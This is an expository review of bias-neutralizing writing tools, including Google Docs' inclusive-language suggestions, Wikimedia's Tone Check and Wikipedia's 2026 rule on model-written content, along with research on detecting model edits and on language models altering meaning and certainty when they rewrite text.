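Google told Vice that its models learned from millions of common phrases and could "reflect some human cognitive biases", and that it might never have a complete solution. It told The Washington Times that its inclusive-language suggestions could "over or undercorrect certain phrases" and that it had paused them for review. The suggestions were gone from Google Docs by noon on April 26, 2022, less than four weeks after the announcement. On May 20 Google paused the rollout of the whole set of suggestions, except for customers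 already testing them.

In August 2023, Google (2023) introduced a successor called Proofread as part of a paid AI add-on. Its announcement lists suggestions for spelling, grammar, conciseness, active voice, wording and splitting long sentences, but not for inclusive language.

Microsoft's and Google's announcements give no figures on how often writers accept an inclusive suggestion or on whether the change affects readers. The 1973 study by Bem and Bem was about people reading job advertisements, so an employer can't infer from it whether underlining "chairman" in a word processor will bring in more applications.

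### Wikimedia's Tone Check

Wikimedia's Tone Check finds loaded wording but leaves the rewriting to the person. According to Wikipedia's *Edit check/Tone Check*, when somebody adds text to an article, a BERT model looks for promotional, derogatory or otherwise subjective language in it, and the software then asks the contributor to reconsider the tone. The default settings in Wikimedia's *ToneCheck.js* require a prediction value of 0.8 out of 1, so the prompt should appear only for fairly high-confidence predictions.

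This division of labor avoids several problems of automatic neutralizing. The contributor has presumably read the source and can tell whether "exposed" is an accusation or an established fact. The model writes no text, so it cannot add words. But a beginner has to work out a better sentence alone and may give up.

Wikimedia's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* describes a trial that began in September 2025 on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias. Some newcomers and less experienced editors saw a Tone Check prompt when the model found a problem, and a comparison group did not. One main measure was the share of new-content edits published without biased language. Another was the share that other editors didn't undo within 48 hours. The second measure is more convincing because it depends on the judgment of people who had no part in building the detector.

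The team wrote down in advance what it would do with each result:

| Result | Planned response |
|---|---|
| At least 20% fewer people finish their edits | Pause, and perhaps limit the number of prompts |
| More edits reverted, or more contributors blocked | Pause and look for patterns of abuse |
| More edits that are free of biased language and not reverted | Expand |
| More edits free of biased language, but also more reverts | Pause and examine the detector |
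| No improvement and no disruption | Pause and find out why |

In an early analysis, other editors reverted 24.7% of the edits that had triggered several prompts and 13.8% of those that had triggered one. Text with several promotional passages is likely to be worse to begin with, so this difference doesn't show that the prompts did harm. Only the comparison group can show what would have happened without the prompts. In the early data, people also dismissed the prompt at different rates on desktop computers and on phones.

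By May 2026, Wikimedia's task list showed that the trial had finished and that Tone Check was on by default at its partner wikis. The task of extending it to all wikis was still open. Under the team's own rules, this sequence suggests a favorable result, but it doesn't show how large the effect was, and a rollout can also go ahead for other reasons.

The Wikimedia trial is unusual because it measures what people do. It records whether contributors changed their sentences and whether other editors kept or removed the result. The 294 readers of gender-fair German and the 147 Americans who compared GPT-4's rewrites with those of Wikipedia editors only gave opinions about texts, which are good evidence of how the wording came across. The Wikimedia trial tested the effect of prompting writers, and it was not designed to show whether readers of a more neutral article believe or do anything different.

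Wikimedia is also preparing a task for people with fewer than 100 edits. It plans to use the same model to highlight promotional or otherwise non-neutral sentences in published articles, have newcomers rewrite them, and compare their edits with those of a control group. Wikimedia's designers say many new volunteers find neutral writing unintuitive, which may be why newcomers made relatively few of the neutrality edits in the 2019 corpus. The model's false alarms may matter more here than in Tone Check, since a newcomer who trusts the highlight could tone down a sentence that was fine.

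### Wikipedia's rules on text from language models

Wikimedia builds the software, but each language edition's volunteers set their own editorial rules. On March 20, 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia adopted a guideline that prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content" (quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, 2026). The older rule covered only new articles written from scratch. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026).

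There are two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate articles from other languages if, according to Quartz, they know the source language well enough to check the result.

Volunteers' workload was part of the reason for the ban. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an account of editors "being overwhelmed" by reports of problems with model-written text. Editors had already changed the deletion rules in August 2025 to let administrators remove obviously machine-generated, unchecked articles without the usual week of discussion, according to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

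The guideline rules out most of what researchers on neutralizing have aimed to do. An editor may not paste a biased paragraph from an article into a chatbot and publish the neutral version. The exception for copyediting an editor's own draft is narrow, and a model that adds material when it neutralizes, as GPT-4 did, could easily go beyond it. Tone Check complies with the guideline because the person does the writing.

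Elon Musk's company xAI launched the online encyclopedia Grokipedia in October 2025. xAI's language model, Grok, generates the articles, and Musk has presented the encyclopedia as a correction to what he considers Wikipedia's political bias.

### Can anyone tell that a model did the editing?

A ban on model-written revisions depends on editors noticing them, and neutralizing leaves the fewest traces of any kind of revision. In *WETBench*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well detection programs could tell models' text from human writing in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Four language models did three jobs that Wikipedia editors might give them: writing a paragraph, summarizing an article and neutralizing a biased passage. For each job, half of the texts came from models and half from people, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

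TSM-Bench, the larger version that Quaremba and colleagues published in 2026, uses six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek. It includes trained detectors, which learn from labeled examples of the same task, and zero-shot detectors, which need no such training and look for general signs of machine writing, such as text that a language model can predict unusually well. The table gives average accuracy in English.

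| What the model wrote | Trained detectors | Zero-shot detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of an article | 91% | 58% to 65% |
| Opening paragraph of a section | 87% | 54% to 63% |
| Neutralized paragraph | 80% | 56% to 62% |
| Neutralized single sentence | 64% | 52% to 57% |

Results for neutralized sentences were about the same in Portuguese and Vietnamese, and the 2025 test had found nearly the same pattern. This is because most of the text in a neutralized sentence is still human writing. The models were told to edit lightly and given five examples of how Wikipedia editors do it, and those editors typically delete about 14% of a sentence's words and add about 7%. A paragraph gives the detector more text to analyze.

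Four detectors that people can download ready-made were more than 93% accurate in their usual kind of test, on complete Wikipedia articles that GPT-4o had written from a one-line prompt, but only 47% to 73% accurate on the editing jobs. Quaremba and colleagues found that a detector trained on one-line-prompt articles relied on superficial clues such as heading symbols, which a revised sentence doesn't contain. Training on one editing job didn't help much with the others either, so they recommend training on a mixture.

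If few edits came from models, most of the edits flagged by a detector with 64% accuracy would be the work of people. Suppose that one in ten neutrality edits came from a model and that the detector made mistakes equally often in both directions. Out of 100 edits, it would flag about 6 of the 10 by models and 32 of the 90 by people, so only about one flag in six would be correct. Accusing editors on that basis would drive away volunteers who had done nothing wrong. The 2026 guideline therefore warns reviewers that some people naturally write like a language model and that style alone is not enough reason to act.

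## Meaning lost or altered when language models revise text

The 2022 Arabic rewriter could change only the words it had labeled as having the wrong gender, so it could not damage the rest of the sentence. A general language model asked to revise a page usually writes the whole page again, so the parts that should stay the same do so only if the model reproduces them exactly.

The risk grows with the length of the text. A model with a 99.8% chance of copying each word correctly would return a 25-word sentence intact 95% of the time, but a 500-word page only 37% of the time. (Real changes come in clusters, so these figures only illustrate how small risks add up.)

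Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured such losses without a reference text. A model makes a reversible change, such as splitting an accounting ledger into one file per expense category, then undoes it in a new session. A perfect editor would recover the original document. After one round trip, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost 3% to 6% of the content. After ten, they had lost an average of 25%.

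In Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the same researchers describe this as a stress test with little human checking, and say that commercial systems can reduce the loss by verifying the work. The tasks were also harder than neutralizing a paragraph. The round-trip method would still suit gender rewriting, because changing a man's message into a woman's and back should return the original. It would not work for neutralizing, which removes opinions that can't be recovered from the revised text.

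### Essays that take no side

For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and 55 to write with the option of using GPT-4o mini however they liked. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on the model than among those who wrote without one. This is a relative increase, such as a hypothetical rise from 30% to about 51%.

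The study randomized only access to the model. Participants chose how much to use it, and 28 of the 55 had it write little or none of their text. People without a firm opinion about money may be more willing to let a model write for them, in which case some of the heavy users would have written neutral essays anyway. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as people who had written alone.

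A second study, by Abdulhai and colleagues, examined how models change finished drafts. It used 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, arguing for or against self-driving cars. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the comments, and asked for five kinds of revision, ranging from general changes to grammar corrections only.

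One student concluded that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude reversed the student's reason, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, which the new reason no longer supported. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it can introduce the cars efficiently.

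In another essay, a student listed four arguments against self-driving cars before concluding in favor of them. When asked for a general revision, GPT-5 mini kept the arguments in favor and reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect.

### What embedding distance can show

Abdulhai and colleagues measured such changes across all the essays by the distance between the embeddings of each draft and its revision. Embeddings of whole texts are close together when the texts have similar meanings. The students' revisions moved the embeddings short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further, mostly in the same direction, and often into a region that contained no student essays.

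The researchers report large shifts even for "minimal" edits, but the wording of that request undermines the result. It told the model to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which allows it to replace every sentence. A second measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares how often each word occurs in two texts:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

Here P and Q are the word frequencies of the two texts and M is their average. The score is 0 if the frequencies are identical and rises as the texts share fewer words. Students' revisions scored around 0.2 to 0.3. Claude's general revisions averaged 0.476, while the three models' "minimal" revisions averaged 0.57 to 0.62. Claude therefore replaced more words when asked for a minimal revision than when asked for a general one.

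The grammar request restricted the models, and the essays shifted much less under it. The average shift on one embedding scale was 0.010 to 0.013 without the expert's comments, compared with 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini with them. Much of the shift probably came from the comments, which often concerned the argument itself. But the students had the same comments and, according to the paper, shifted their essays less than the models did.

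An embedding distance shows that a text has changed as a whole, but not which claim changed, or whether any did. A more formal tone also moves an essay's embedding, and the "minimal" revisions cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. The distance can also miss a single changed claim, as BLEU and BERTScore can. On the test set into which Pauli and colleagues had planted factual errors, the correlation between embedding similarity and human ratings of how well the content survived was 0.01, compared with 0.62 on ordinary outputs. The evidence that models change people's conclusions therefore comes more from the examples and the classification of stances than from the distances.

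### From "may" to "is"

Newer measures test for specific kinds of change. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines changes in certainty, which can occur even when the topic and the facts stay the same. In its opening example, a radiology report gives lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, but a model's paraphrase gives it as the explanation.

GPT-5.4 mini compared each original with its rewrite, both unlabeled, and picked the one that expressed its main finding with more certainty. It judged each pair twice, with the texts in opposite orders, and contradictory answers counted as a tie. On 240 pairs, the model's answers correlated better with the consensus of human raters (0.47) than the average rater's did (0.34). That makes it a reasonable substitute for one rater, but the 129 raters agreed poorly with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25).

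Five models paraphrased single sentences reporting scientific findings and changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of them. When asked to rewrite the findings for a newspaper, they changed it in 44% to 75%. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, although GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 did both about equally often on scientific findings. Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed it in fewer newspaper rewrites than Claude Haiku 4.5 (56% against 75%), but GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.4 nano.

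The figures were much lower for whole documents, at 15% to 25% of claims in scientific abstracts and 2% to 5% of sentences in radiology reports. The method for documents has been tested less against human judgment, so it is unclear how much of this drop is real.

When GPT-4 neutralized Wikipedia sentences, it sometimes made the opposite change and turned a claim into a more cautious one, for example by replacing "especially because" with "possibly because". The direction probably depends on the request, since newspapers favor more confident statements than neutral writing does. Belem and colleagues did not test neutralizing.

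### How a rewrite hides a changed claim

A developer might ask a second model to check whether a rewriter has changed a claim. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested such checks in November 2026 by planting one known error in each of 80 English passages. Forty errors changed a statement's certainty or necessity, 29 changed a frequency or quantity, and 11 changed its precision, such as "roughly 1.5 percent water" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent water".

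Four judge models saw each error in three conditions. In the first, the rest of the passage was unchanged. In the second, Gemma 4 had reworded everything except the sentence with the error, which it had to copy exactly. The third used the same rewrites but gave the judges a short checklist covering facts, qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and cause. The judges had to say whether the passage still had the same meaning as the original, and the right answer was always no. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the altered passage.

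| Judge | Error alone | Error in a rewritten passage | Rewritten passage, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Among passages with a usable answer in both conditions, rewriting raised false approvals by 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points, and the checklist cut them by 24.0 to 76.0 points. In one passage, "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" became "We always mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected this change when it appeared alone but approved the rewritten passage, calling the change a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

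Of 24 rewrites reviewed, 20 appeared to alter something besides the planted claim. The experiment therefore did not isolate the effect of rewording, but the extra changes also gave the judges more reasons to reject the passages they approved. Only three of the eight comparisons met the standards Kaliutau had set in advance, mostly because some answers were missing, though those answers could not have changed the direction of any comparison. The judges were small or fast models, and stronger ones might have caught more.

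### When drift looks like debiasing

These results complicate the testing of neutrality tools, because a classifier that sees only the output will probably rate an essay with no position as neutral, whatever the writer wanted to argue. Readers may approve too, as the 147 Americans did when GPT-4 softened sentences more than Wikipedia's editors had. If a model tends to drop people's conclusions whenever it rewrites, the lost conclusions will raise the tool's score and look like successful debiasing.

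For an encyclopedia article, losing the writer's verdict may be what the editor wants. For an opinion piece, it destroys the message.

A useful control would be to give the same model the same texts with a request unrelated to viewpoint, such as correcting the spelling. If the neutrality score rises nearly as much, the tool's instructions about bias explain little of the increase. Revision can also shift a text toward one side, as with the self-driving-car essays, where the models' revisions tended to favor the cars. A neutrality test should therefore record which position each text takes before and after rewriting.

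Kaliutau's checklist would need changes to work for neutrality edits. It rejects any rewrite that drops a claim or alters certainty, so it would reject the change from "exposed" to "described" in the McCain headline. The checker would need as input the judgment the rewriter was supposed to remove, and would then have to count every other changed claim as an error.

Near-copies can inflate such scores, so *perturber* (2026), a service that makes altered versions of texts for testing, reports both the judge's verdict and the edit distance, which measures how much of the text changed. The judge approved every formatting change but only 74% of the word changes.

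### Returning edits instead of a new text

One remedy is to have the model return a list of replacements and let an ordinary program apply them, so the rest of the text stays unchanged.

Search-and-replace instructions can produce the wrong text even when the model makes no mistakes. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested them with replacements worked out from the correct answers, and 11 of 97 cases still came out wrong, always because the search phrase occurred more than once and the program changed the wrong place. Instructions with line numbers avoided this but used 17% to 64% more tokens. A program could also refuse any instruction whose search phrase has more than one match.

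Giving a model editing tools does not ensure that it makes small edits. When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for writing files and running code, the models lost an average of six percentage points more content than they did without the tools. The models used the file-writing tool more than they ran code, and they also had more text to process. The researchers describe their setup as basic, so a better one might help.

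A list of edits limits where mistakes can occur but does not prevent them. Changing "often" to "always" takes a single replacement.

### Limiting what may change

The best evidence on whether models can limit their edits comes from grammar correction, and it partly contradicts the bleak findings from the student essays. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested seven models on sentences by learners of English. When simply asked to correct the errors, the models made many needless changes. Telling them to make minimal edits raised F0.5 by 1.1 to 10.9 points for six of them, but recall fell by 6 to 22 points, so the models missed more real errors.

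Karpo and Chernodub then refined the instructions to specify what to fix and what to leave alone, and had the models correct several sentences per request, which also reduced overcorrection. With these changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.32 on a standard test, close to the 78.70 of the best single model trained for the task. A strong general model can therefore edit with restraint. However, Gemini's precision was 82%, so nearly one in five of its edits differed from the reference corrections. Grammar also has a fairly fixed list of errors, while biased wording does not.

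Models can make fewer unnecessary changes without performing worse. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted bugs in 400 programming problems and found that even strong models such as GPT-5.5 rewrote code needlessly. An instruction to preserve the original code cut the excess changes by a third and slightly raised the share of successful repairs. Training can also help. *Bridging the Editing Gap in LLMs* (2025) reports that a model trained on targeted edits outperformed leading models of its time by up to 10%.

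Software can also enforce the limit, as the Arabic rewriter did. This works when a program can identify the relevant words in advance, as it often can with pronouns. It works less well for viewpoint bias, because most of the biased passages in the WIKIBIAS data were longer than one word.

### Checklists and human approval

The evidence for checklists is strongest when a separate judge uses them. Belem and colleagues gave similar instructions to the rewriting models, telling them to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty. The share of paraphrases that changed the certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and the share of newspaper rewrites that did so fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common.

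It would make sense to combine the two by having a judge with a checklist reject bad rewrites and the rewriter try again. Belem and colleagues suggested a similar use of a verifier but did not test it. The main unknown is how many good rewrites a checklist would reject. Kaliutau did not include valid paraphrases, and the only acceptable version the judges saw was the original with a heading added. GLM wrongly rejected 8 of 77 of these with the checklist and 4 of 78 without it.

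Many researchers who built rewriters recommend that a person approve the result, but there is little evidence that people notice lost meaning. The heavy users in the essay study felt the text was not in their voice but were still satisfied with it. The people who rated certainty often disagreed about which of two sentences was more certain. None of these studies measured how many changed claims a writer catches before approving a revision.

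How changes are shown to people probably matters. Kaliutau recommends showing the original phrase next to the edited sentence, which makes a change from "roughly" to "exactly" easy to see. This is simple with a list of edits but much harder with a regenerated passage, because in a typical rewrite from the audit only about a fifth of the wording outside the planted sentence still lined up with the original.
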